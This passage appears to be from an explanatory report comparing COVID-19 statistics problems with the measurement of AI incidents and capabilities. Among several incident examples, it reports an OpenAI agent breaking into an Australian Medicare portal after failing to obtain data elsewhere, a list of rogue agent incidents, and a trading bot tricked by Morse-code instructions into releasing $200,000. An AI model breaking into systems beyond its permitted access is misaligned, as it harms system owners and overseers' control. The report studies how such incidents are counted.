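| Positive people ÷ all tests | 18% | 23% |
| Positive people ÷ people tested | 20% | 30% |

To calculate the positivity rate, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) divided positive tests by all tests. Madison's health department divided positive people by all tests, and for a time Wisconsin's state health department divided positive people by people tested. A Madison resident could find three official rates for the same outbreak. The differences grew as people took repeat tests. By the time Madison's health department explained its method, 202,984 people in the county had taken 366,896 tests, so dividing by people instead of tests made the rate 1.8 times as high.

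South Carolina's health department, DHEC, changed its formula for test positivity in February 2021. It had been counting people, which suited the early months, when the aim was to find new patients. That became harder once much of the population had taken a test, so the department began counting tests, as the CDC did. DHEC (2021) warned residents that they would see a "big drop" in positivity and that the virus was spreading as much as before. It also recalculated the whole series and kept the old one available. In its announcement, the department initially misidentified the formula it had been using and had to issue a correction.

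### Mixing tests for current and past infection

A viral test shows whether a person is infected now, while an antibody test shows whether they were infected in the past. In May 2020 the CDC confirmed to journalists at The Atlantic that it was counting both kinds of test together in its national figures. Route Fifty's *How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?* (2020), a reprint of their article, reports that Pennsylvania, Texas, Georgia and Vermont were doing the same and that Virginia had only just stopped. As late as 18 May, the CDC's website said its figures included only viral tests.

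Mixing the tests raised the total number of tests, which made the country look better at finding sick people. It also tended to lower positivity, since antibody tests were meant for the general population, most of whom had never had the virus. Both effects made the epidemic look better controlled, and governors were using these numbers to decide when to reopen their states.

The size of the error is hard to establish. On the day the CDC changed the description of its data, it added 630,205 tests and 52,429 positives, a rate of 8%, compared with about 15% for all earlier tests. Some of that drop was probably real, because positivity had been falling across the country for weeks, but the national trend included figures from states that combined viral and antibody tests. The daily test count had also grown from 147,000 to 413,000 in a month. If antibody tests made up a third of that increase,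 the country was doing only about 324,000 viral tests a day.

Pennsylvania's method of dating antibody results made things worse. According to Spotlight PA (2020), a local news organisation, the state assigned a positive result to the day the patient's symptoms began and a negative one to the day the laboratory reported it. One critic described this as "backdating the numerator and inflating the denominator", because it moved positives to earlier dates while negatives accumulated on recent ones.

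The Hill's *Watchdog report finds delays, testing inaccuracies in government response to COVID-19* reports that government auditors found some states counting the people they had tested and others counting samples. A national total that adds people to samples has no clear unit.

### How AI incidents enter a database

There is no equivalent of public COVID-19 testing for AI incidents. An incident reaches a public database only after somebody notices that an AI system was involved and tells others, and usually only if a journalist thinks it is worth a story.

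The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which represents "public incidents" and not everything known within the industry, according to its guide. Most of its early entries came from a research assistant who searched Google for key words from an initial list of links and opened relevant results from the first three pages. People now submit reports, and editors also search the press.

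The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. It includes both incidents, in which harm has occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

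The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity of harm (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The tracker does not collect incidents itself.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| How entries arrive | People submit reports and editors search the press | Software groups news articles by event | Language models classify the AI Incident Database's entries |
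| What it includes | Reported cases of harm or near-harm | Incidents and hazards | No additional events |
| Latest total | Numbering reached 1618 at the end of July 2026 | About 17,000 in mid-September 2026 | No independent total |

The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, partly because it includes hazards. On one day in September, eight of the 17 newest entries in the OECD's monitor, AIM, were hazards. They included a warning from China's minister of state security and a call for regulation by the United Nations human rights chief. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed to slow down AI development for safety reasons, AIM recorded that as a hazard too. Warnings may be worth tracking, but counting them together with actual harm repeats the CDC's mistake of combining two kinds of test.

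Automated grouping causes errors in both directions. AI executives' calls for a slowdown appear in two entries with the same date, while another entry combines a break-in by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit against the company. The total can also fall. The OECD showed about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September, and about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September. The cause is unclear, though removing duplicates could have this effect. There may also be a series break, because the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a different method for entries before November 2024.

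None of these totals measures how many people AI has harmed. One OECD entry covers a romance scam in Taiwan with more than 20,000 victims, and another covers a single influencer in Mexico whose likeness appeared in fake videos. Weighting entries by severity would help if reviewers could agree on severity. In MIT's pilot study, two reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus about as well as the reviewers had matched each other. MIT can therefore automate the ratings, but they remain imprecise.

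### More searching, more incidents

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, over a third more than the 109 that Atherton, one of its editors, had counted in the previous three months or the 108 in the three before that. At least 15 of these entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that fake videos around Kosovo's election had led him to search the local press and then work backwards through older stories. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

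Longer trends have the same weakness. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That figure includes any growth in press coverage and in editors' searching. Real harm has very likely increased, since far more people now use AI, but the 50% figure doesn't show by how much. Our World in Data charts the same counts in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, and cautions that they are probably too low and that the figures for past years keep changing.

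Companies' own monitoring also adds entries. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had caught hostile groups using its models for weapons work, propaganda and cyberattacks. The OECD's monitor soon had two entries about it, on consecutive days. A company that never looked for such misuse would have nothing to announce, so its models would appear safer.

New legal duties have a similar effect. The European Union and California now require large AI developers to report certain serious incidents, including some they could once have kept to themselves. When such a duty begins, the number of reports may jump whether or not AI has become more dangerous. A duty can also leave gaps, as home tests did, because rules for large developers don't cover someone who downloads an open model and runs it on her own computer.

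The length of OpenAI's list of misbehaviour by its own agents depends on how closely the company monitors them and how much it discloses. The company had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The agents may have behaved worse in those two months, or the company may have examined that period more closely or not yet published later cases. If OpenAI became more open, the list would grow even if its agents were behaving better.

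Comparing companies by such lists could make the one with less misbehavior look worse. Suppose one company's agents misbehave 40 times in a year, and the company finds 32 of these cases and publishes 16. A second company's agents misbehave 400 times, but the company finds only 20 cases and publishes two. The more careful company's list is eight times as long, although its agents misbehaved a tenth as often.

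The same problem could affect formal estimates of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that revise their estimates as new evidence arrives, including observed incidents. If such a model counted published incidents as all the incidents that occurred, its estimate of the danger would rise every time a company disclosed more. Modellers would also have to estimate the detection rate for AI incidents, and nobody has a good figure for that.

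### Incidents per user, hour or task

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people use AI. If agents cause 10 incidents in a million hours of work and then 20 in four million hours, the number of incidents has doubled but the rate has halved. The count is the better guide to total harm, while the rate is better for judging whether the agents are becoming safer.

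Each denominator has its own problems. Dividing by users treats someone who asks a chatbot one question a month like someone who talks to it all day. Hours of agent work measure exposure better, but a faster agent does more in an hour and so has more opportunities to cause harm. Dividing by tasks can dilute the rate, as happens with test positivity. If agents cause 20 incidents in 1,000 long tasks, the rate is 2%. If customers also give them 9,000 short tasks, which cause nine incidents, the overall rate drops to 0.29%, although the agents are no more reliable on long tasks than before.

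The companies that run AI systems hold most of this information, because they record accounts, running time and requests. Some self-driving car companies publish rates. Waymo, for example, reports its robotaxis' crashes per million miles. Cars record their mileage and crashes are hard to miss, so both numbers in the rate are fairly reliable. No comparable rate has become standard for chatbots or agents. Their developers would have to publish usage figures and find a consistent way to detect harm.

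The OECD offers one denominator, the total volume of AI news. It says on its monitor's front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have declined as a share of AI news. That share can fall simply because newspapers run more stories about AI products and stock prices, just as screening healthy people lowers test positivity.

### Finding new kinds of harm

For some purposes a biased count is good enough. One well-documented case can show that a type of harm is possible, and a company can start to guard against it without knowing how common it is. In one entry that Atherton lists, a user reportedly got a trading bot to hand over $200,000 in digital tokens by writing instructions in Morse code. In Florida, scammers reportedly sent the owners of missing dogs AI-generated pictures of their pets and demanded money for vet bills. According to MIT's update, incident reports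 have helped make aviation, healthcare and nuclear power safer by revealing recurring risks.

A media-based collection can also show which subjects are getting more attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A rising share is a reason to investigate, but it may reflect what journalists find interesting. A theme's share can also fall while the related harm increases.

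AI incident databases are useful for harms that somebody has found, but much less useful for ruling out others. The oldest of the fake political videos from Kosovo dated from August 2025, and local media had reported on it. It entered the AI Incident Database only in mid-2026, after an editor searched for such cases.

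## Delay: why the newest figures mislead

The last term of the counting identity, the share of cases reported so far, rises as late reports arrive. Infections that nobody detects, by contrast, usually stay undetected. The figure for a day last spring may be almost complete, while yesterday's figure, the one officials are waiting for, may be missing half its cases.

### Two kinds of delay

Some of the delay comes from the disease. People who died of COVID-19 usually did so weeks after catching it, so even a country that recorded every death instantly would have waited weeks to see a lockdown reduce deaths. Reporting adds more delay, because a doctor has to certify the death, an office has to register it and a health department has to enter it in a database.

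How reporting delay affects a chart depends on which date the dashboard assigns to each event. Suppose a country's hospitals admit 100 patients on Monday, and daily admissions then rise by 20 each day to reach 180 on Friday. The hospitals report 50% of each day's admissions the same day, 30% a day later and 20% two days later.

| Day of admission | Reported the same day | One day later | Two days later | Known on Friday evening | Eventual total |
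|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 60 | 36 | 24 | 120 | 120 |
| Wednesday | 70 | 42 | 28 | 140 | 140 |
| Thursday | 80 | 48 | – | 128 | 160 |
| Friday | 90 | – | – | 90 | 180 |

On Friday evening, a chart of patients by date of admission shows 140 for Wednesday, 128 for Thursday and 90 for Friday. Admissions actually rose by more than a quarter over those two days, but the chart shows a fall of more than a third because some reports haven't arrived yet. Late reports will correct Friday's figure by Sunday, but the weekend's figures will then be incomplete and show another false decline.

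A chart by date of report has no such dip. Friday's reports cover 90 of Friday's patients, 48 of Thursday's and 28 of Wednesday's, a total of 166, up from 146 on Thursday. The chart correctly shows a rise, but Friday's figure is too low because it mixes in patients from earlier days, when fewer people were admitted. Once an epidemic shrinks, the same mixing makes the figure too high. If nobody went into hospital at the weekend, the chart would still show 86 new patients on Saturday and 36 on Sunday.

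Ohio's dashboard counted cases by the date symptoms began, which adds the time people wait before taking a test to the reporting delay. *A Machine Learning Model for Nowcasting Epidemic Incidence* (Sahai, Gurukar and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the chart from 1 December 2020, on which the health department had shaded the last 21 days grey to warn that they were incomplete. The count for 1 November took about seven weeks to settle.

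### Germany's hospitalisation figure

In November 2021 Germany chose an indicator with an even longer delay, the 7-day hospitalisation incidence, as its main guide to pandemic restrictions. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) explain in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* that it counted people whose positive test a local health authority had registered in the past seven days and who went into hospital at any time, per 100,000 inhabitants. Despite the indicator's name, the seven days applied to the registration of the test, not to the hospital admission. COVID-19 didn't have to be the main reason for the hospital stay.

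Suppose the authority registers a woman's positive test on 1 December, she goes into hospital on 9 December, and the report of her admission arrives on 12 December. She then counts towards the figures for 1 to 7 December, because their seven-day windows include her test, but not towards the figure for the day she was admitted. Nobody could have counted her on 1 December, because she was still at home. Germany would have published incomplete figures even if every hospital had reported instantly, because the definition added the delay between test and admission to the delay in reporting.

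The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health agency, defended this definition as "a compromise between timeliness and data quality". *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues, 2025) quotes this phrase and calls the definition somewhat unintuitive. Under this definition, the figure contained only 50–60% of the hospitalisations it would eventually include on the day it was first published. It reached about 85% after 14 days, and even after 70 days, the additions still to come amounted to more than 3%.

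A chart of such figures almost always slopes down at the end. If the true incidence had stayed at 5.0 for two weeks, the chart would have shown about 4.25 for the earlier date and 2.75 for the latest one, an apparent fall of 35%. If the true incidence had risen by half in those two weeks, the line would still have sloped down.

The federal and state governments agreed on thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 for deciding how strict restrictions should be. Officials compared these with the frozen value, the figure first published for a date, before any later additions. When the frozen value was 55% of the final value, a final value of 5.0 meant a frozen value of 2.75, below the first threshold. The final value had to reach about 5.5 before the frozen value reached 3.

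This approach was defensible. A government that knows its figure is 55% complete can lower its thresholds to compensate. Today's frozen value and last week's are about equally incomplete, so comparing them gives roughly the right trend. Wolffram and colleagues acknowledge that a legal rule needs a simple, unambiguous number, and that it would be difficult to write a complex statistical model into a binding document.

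But this depends on a stable share of hospitalisations being reported on time, and in Germany that share varied a lot. Bremen reported more than 75% of its hospitalisations on the same day, while Saxony and Hamburg reported less than 50%. If the final value had been 5.0 in both Bremen and Saxony, Bremen's frozen value would have been above 3.75 and Saxony's below 2.5, so only Bremen would have crossed the first threshold. Delays also tend to grow when hospitals are under strain, so the frozen value was likely to be furthest below the final value when restrictions were most urgent.

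### How nowcasting works

A nowcast is a statistical estimate of what an incomplete figure will be once all the reports are in. Economists routinely nowcast gross domestic product. The methods for nowcasting counts come from insurance, where companies have to set aside money for accidents that customers haven't yet reported.

The table of hospital admissions above is a small version of what statisticians call a reporting triangle. Each row is an event date and each column is a reporting delay. The cells at the bottom right are empty because those reports have not arrived yet, and the nowcast estimates the missing counts.

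The statistician starts with the complete rows, Monday to Wednesday, and works out the delay distribution, meaning the share of reports that arrive after each number of days. Here it is 50%, 30% and 20%. Adding these up gives the share that is usually known after a given time, which is 50% on the same day, 80% a day later and 100% after two days. She then scales up each incomplete row:

**nowcast = count reported so far ÷ share usually reported by then**

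Friday's 90 becomes 90 ÷ 0.5 = 180, and Thursday's 128 becomes 128 ÷ 0.8 = 160. The false decline disappears. Sahai and colleagues used the same formula for Ohio, but trained a machine-learning model to predict the missing share from the number of days elapsed, the day of the week and the count so far.

The share of cases reported within a given number of days varies, so a nowcast should come with an interval that is widest for the newest dates. In Ohio, nearly all cases were still missing from the data on the day symptoms began. If 2% of cases are usually reported that quickly, 40 reports imply 2,000 cases and 30 imply 1,500, so ten people getting early results can change the estimate by 500. Sahai and colleagues concluded that the data from the first three or four days were too unreliable to use without caution.

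### A live test of eight methods

Most earlier studies had tested nowcasting on old data, which hides problems that analysts face in real time, such as sudden revisions and tight deadlines. Wolffram and colleagues registered their criteria in advance and then collected daily nowcasts from eight teams from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. Six teams were academic, one was from the RKI and one from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In each nowcast, a team estimated the final hospitalisation figure for that day and for each of the previous 28 days. The researchers compared these estimates with the figures as they stood on 8 August 2022.

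Most of the nowcasting methods removed about 80% of the error in the uncorrected figures, and the best removed about 90%. Nowcasting can be as simple as multiplying the uncorrected figures by a correction factor. For the most recent days, an average of all eight nowcasts did better than any single one.

The teams were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. A 95% interval should contain the final value 95% of the time, but almost all the methods produced intervals that were too narrow. Most teams also ignored hospitalisations reported more than about 40 days late, which made their estimates slightly too low. The most accurate single method allowed for delays of up to 84 days and also used the number of confirmed cases.

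The two methods with the most realistic intervals based them on the errors in their own earlier nowcasts, whereas the others relied mostly on their models' assumptions. Amaral and colleagues later applied a similar idea to all eight methods. They compared each method's past nowcasts with the outcomes and stretched or shrank its new nowcasts accordingly, which improved almost every method.

The researchers who ran the test underestimated the delays too. They had expected the data to be stable 100 days after the study ended, but the RKI was still adding to it after that. In retrospect they would have preferred to count only hospitalisations reported within a fixed time, such as 40 days. Someone who enters hospital months after a positive test may well be there for another reason, so including every late report doesn't necessarily make the figure a better measure of the epidemic.

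The direction of the figure may matter more to a minister than its exact value. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* (Rieger, Liu and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the same nowcasts had correctly shown hospitalisations rising or falling over seven days. Depending on the method, they were right 72–85% of the time. Hospitalisations fell in 93 of the 159 periods, so always guessing "falling" would have been right 58% of the time. The nowcasts therefore added useful information but were far from infallible. Most of their mistakes were false alarms about a rise. Nowcasts of a fall were correct in 87–99% of cases, compared with only 60–74% for nowcasts of a rise.

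### When the delays change

Nowcasting assumes reports will arrive about as fast as they did in recent weeks. In the earlier example, suppose overworked hospitals report only 40% of Friday's admissions on the same day. The statistician sees 72 patients, divides by the usual same-day share of 0.5 and gets 144. Admissions appear to have fallen from Thursday's 160 when they have risen to 180.

In mid-November 2021, patients overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony and reporting suddenly slowed, so most methods produced nowcasts that were too low. Wolffram and colleagues knew about the disruption and put a warning on their website, which was a better safeguard than anything in the models. Slow reporting after the Easter weekend of 2022 also made the nowcasts for the whole country too low. In Bremen, officials deleted a batch of apparently faulty entries on 12 and 13 January, so the nowcasts made just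 before then were too high.

The most accurate method had a different weakness, because it assumed that a constant share of people with confirmed infections would go into hospital. When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, that share fell and the method's estimates were too high for a while. The other methods avoided this mistake because they did not use case numbers.

### Old scores for new AI models

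Measurements of AI capability also reach the public late. A company trains a model, lets its own staff use it, and tests it before releasing it. Outside researchers may then need more time to run their own tests.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, reduces this delay for the state government more than for the public. Developers must publish a report on a new model's features and risks before they deploy it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. While a model is only in internal use, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, in the law's words as quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

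Three months can be a long time in AI. If a measure such as the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, a published value is too low by this factor:

**2^(age of the value ÷ doubling time)**

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month-old value is too low by a factor of about 1.8. After six months the factor is 3.2, and after a year it is 10. A German frozen value that was 55% complete was too low by about the same factor as the three-month-old value. But the RKI kept correcting the German figure as reports arrived, while an AI score remains the latest available value until somebody tests a newer model.

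As with case counts, the growth rate is safer than the level as long as the delay stays the same. If every score is three months old when it appears, the curve is three months late but has the right slope. But suppose companies begin to hold their models back for longer, so that the delay grows from one month to four over a year. The scores published that year then cover only nine months of progress. A measure that grew tenfold would appear to have grown by a factor of about 5.6, and people might conclude that AI progress was slowing down.

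### Ninety-seven days to disclose a breach

AI incidents can take even longer to become public. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had been researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so the damage outside the company did not depend on a public release.

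The Australian government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out their contents by date, which lets readers divide the delay into stages.

| Stage | Dates in Australia, 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From the internal record to an email to the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
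| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The stages total 97 days, but the lengths of the first two are uncertain because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the delay before that review was a delay in detection.

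The next month is harder to excuse. OpenAI then sent its warning to a mailbox for public reports of security problems, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, didn't see it for almost 36 hours. Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). His government then took two weeks to confirm the breach, inform him and tell the public.

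The breach seems to have done little harm. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no personal medical data. But a dashboard of AI incidents published in August would not have included this breach, and a serious one that was equally hard to notice would have been counted just as late.

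### Reporting deadlines

California's deadlines have been in force since January 2026. A developer of advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

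New York will allow less time once its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or, under the text on the New York State Senate's website, when it learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

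The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it does not set a deadline in days for them.

Both American deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident. An analysis for the California State Assembly described California's limit as 15 days "of the incident", but the statute counts from discovery. In the Medicare case, 15 days from the breach would have ended in early July, possibly before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Counted from the discovery on 12 August, California's limit would have required a report by 27 August, 69 days after the breach, and New York's by 15 August, 57 days after. The actual notification took 83 days. Even New York's stricter rule would have left more than two-thirds of that delay, because most of it came before the discovery.

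The Medicare breach might not have been reportable anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists one kind of reportable incident as a loss of control over a model that results in death or bodily injury, and this breach injured nobody. Any report would also have gone to an office in California, and the deadlines don't require that office to notify the Australian government.

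The public still has to wait after a company has met its reporting deadline. CalMatters (2025) reports that people can't obtain California's incident reports through public records requests, and that the state will start publishing its own report on incidents in 2027. New York's reports will also be exempt from disclosure. The state will publish anonymised and combined information once a year from January 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If an incident happened in January 2027, New York officials could learn of it within three days, but the public would wait almost a year to see it as part of a total.

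### Why nobody can nowcast AI incidents yet

Scaling up recent AI incident counts, as the German teams did with hospitalisations, would be useful. For example, most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's list of misbehaviour by its agents dated from May or June. A nowcast could estimate how much of the apparent improvement since then would probably disappear as more reports arrived.

To estimate how many recent AI incidents are still unreported, a statistician would need a reporting triangle, with the date of each event, the date of its publication and enough old, nearly complete rows to estimate the usual delays. For COVID-19, Germany had thousands of hospitalisations and a new copy of the data every day. OpenAI's 19 cases are too few to group by month and delay, and the larger public databases mix incidents with very different delays. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public, while the oldest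 fake video from Kosovo took most of a year to enter the AI Incident Database.

The delays are also unlikely to stay the same. When a company searches its old records, as OpenAI did, it may find months of incidents at once, and a nowcast based on that period would poorly predict how quickly later incidents will appear. Better monitoring shortens the time to discovery. From January 2027, New York's law will probably shorten the time to notification, at least for incidents that meet its definition. If reports begin to arrive faster and the statistician keeps dividing by the old, smaller shares, she will make the opposite error to the one in Saxony and announce a surge in incidents that hasn't happened.

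A nowcast uses past reporting delays to estimate what the published count will eventually be. Even with a good record of those delays, it corrects only for late reports and still omits incidents that nobody ever discovers or that the definition of an incident excludes.

Companies and public databases could start collecting the necessary history now by recording four dates for each incident: when it happened, when someone discovered it, when the authorities were told and when the public was told. They would also need to keep old copies of their data, because the current total alone doesn't show how incomplete last year's figures were at the time. California and New York could help by including delays in their annual summaries, without naming any company. In the meantime, a chart of AI incidents by date could at least have a shaded area like Ohio's. Three weeks of shading would be far too little,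 since the Medicare breach would not have appeared on the chart for almost 14 weeks.

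## Replacing an indicator that no longer measures well

Some indicators permanently become less informative, and waiting for late reports doesn't fix them. COVID-19 case counts miss more infections when people stop going to test sites, and a benchmark can't distinguish between new AI systems if they all pass it. Whoever runs the dashboard then has to choose a replacement and work out how its numbers relate to the old ones.

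The CDC faced this problem when the US public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and with it the agency's authority to collect national laboratory results. The CDC was also about to stop compiling national totals of cases and deaths from health departments. *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023) compared ten indicators to find out which of the remaining ones could replace those being lost.

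### How the CDC chose hospital admissions

To measure lag, the researchers shifted each indicator's curve by up to 35 days in either direction against the curve of hospital admissions and noted where the two matched best. They also calculated each indicator's average correlation with the other nine. To measure noise, they compared each indicator with its own value seven days earlier, since a figure that jumps about at random won't resemble last week's. Finally, they measured geographic consistency, which is whether some states always had unusually high or low values. A low score is better here because such consistent differences make a national map hard to interpret.

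| Indicator | Days behind admissions | Average correlation with the others | Signal-to-noise | Geographic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions per 100,000 people | 0 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Cases per 100,000 people | −1 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| COVID-19 share of emergency visits | −4 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Test positivity, national laboratory reporting | −4 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
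| COVID-19 share of deaths, by date of death | 8 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people, by date of report | 21 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Of the ten indicators, hospital admissions ranked first for correlation, third for signal-to-noise and fifth for geographic consistency. Scobie and colleagues judged them a suitable primary indicator because they were timely and did reasonably well on every test. One test isn't enough to choose an indicator, because the old death count was the most consistent across states but the worst on the other three tests.

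These tests can miss serious faults. A slow drift still produces a smooth curve, and laboratory positivity had one of the two smoothest even though its relationship to hospital admissions was changing more than any other indicator's. The correlation test also favours hospital data, because three of the ten indicators come from the same hospital reports and would tend to agree even if those reports were wrong. But emergency visits and death certificates come from other sources and correlated with the other indicators almost as well, so the hospitals were probably recording a real pattern.

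The CDC also changed its source for deaths, from totals by date of report to death certificates, which record the date of death. With this source, trends in the COVID-19 share of deaths were visible 13 days earlier. Using a share also reduces the problem of late reports, because certificates for COVID-19 and for other causes arrive at about the same speed. If 60% of each have arrived, the share is the same as it will be when the rest arrive. The lead may be shorter for someone following the figures live, because the 13-day estimate came from older data in which most of the gaps had been filled.

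For the previous year, the CDC had also rated every county low, medium or high on its COVID-19 Community Levels. New ratings based on hospital admissions alone agreed with the old ones more than 99% of the time, across 3,220 counties and 13 months. High agreement was to be expected, because admissions were the main component of the old levels and both systems used the same cut-offs. The agreement shows that people could go on reading the map as before, but not that either version measured the epidemic well. Most of the disagreements came in February and March 2022, when infections were high, and in those cases the old level was more cautious.

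### Converting one indicator into another

The CDC needed new map categories for the replacement indicators. It fitted a straight line between each indicator and hospital admissions, then used the slope to convert admission rates into thresholds for that indicator. For example, positivity in a network of more than 450 laboratories rose by 1.02 percentage points for each extra admission per 100,000 people, so admission rates of 5, 10, 15 and 20 became positivity thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The slope for emergency visits was 0.31, which gave thresholds of 1.5%, 3%, 4.5% and 6%.

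An exchange rate like this goes out of date. Scobie and colleagues calculated the slopes for two periods, and several had changed a lot.

| Indicator | Slope, October 2020 to March 2022 | Slope, April 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity, national laboratory reporting | 0.49 | 1.37 |
| Positivity, network of 450 laboratories | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| COVID-19 share of emergency visits | 0.23 | 0.31 |
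| COVID-19 patients' share of inpatient beds | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| COVID-19 patients' share of intensive care beds | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people, by date of death | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Ten admissions per 100,000 corresponded to a national positivity of about 5% in the first period and about 14% in the second. Using the old slope to convert 14% positivity into admissions would have given 28 per 100,000 instead of ten. Positivity had risen relative to admissions because far fewer people were taking laboratory tests, partly because many now tested at home. Another possible reason is that laboratories had become less likely to report negative results.

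The slope for deaths fell for a different reason. Vaccines, earlier infections, better treatment and new variants had made the average infection less deadly, while the death count still measured deaths well. A change in the ratio between two indicators can show that something has shifted, but identifying the cause requires outside knowledge, in this case about testing volumes and immunity.

The choice of period also matters when analysts check whether one series can replace another. The two death series had a correlation of 0.79 over the whole two and a half years, but only 0.41 from April 2022. Big waves make almost any two pandemic indicators rise and fall together, so an agency that tests a replacement only on data from the worst months will probably overrate it.

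### METR's time horizon

Researchers who measure AI have to replace their indicators much more often, because AI systems become too capable for the tests to measure. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and has revised it several times since. The revisions also matter outside research. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

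METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one slow attempt. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

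An AI system then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line, to the results:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)**

A system has a 50% chance of success on a task whose length equals its time horizon. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. A system with a two-hour time horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

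The time horizon measures difficulty, though it is often mistaken for the time an AI system can work unattended. The systems usually finish several times faster than the people did. A system with a given horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

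The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR scored them for 16 kinds of "messiness". The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task may take an employee who knows the project much less time.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but calculates it from the same curve rather than measuring it separately. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that the curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks independently. Better results on very hard tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon.

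### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems pass nearly all of it and it can no longer separate them. Suppose the first model scores 50% and each later one makes half as many mistakes as the one before. The second model gains 25 points, but the sixth gains only 1.6, and a reader of the chart would think progress had stopped. Tests also fail at the bottom of their range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Similarly, the CDC's hospital admission levels were too coarse to show changes when admissions were low, so it split the lower categories for its maps.

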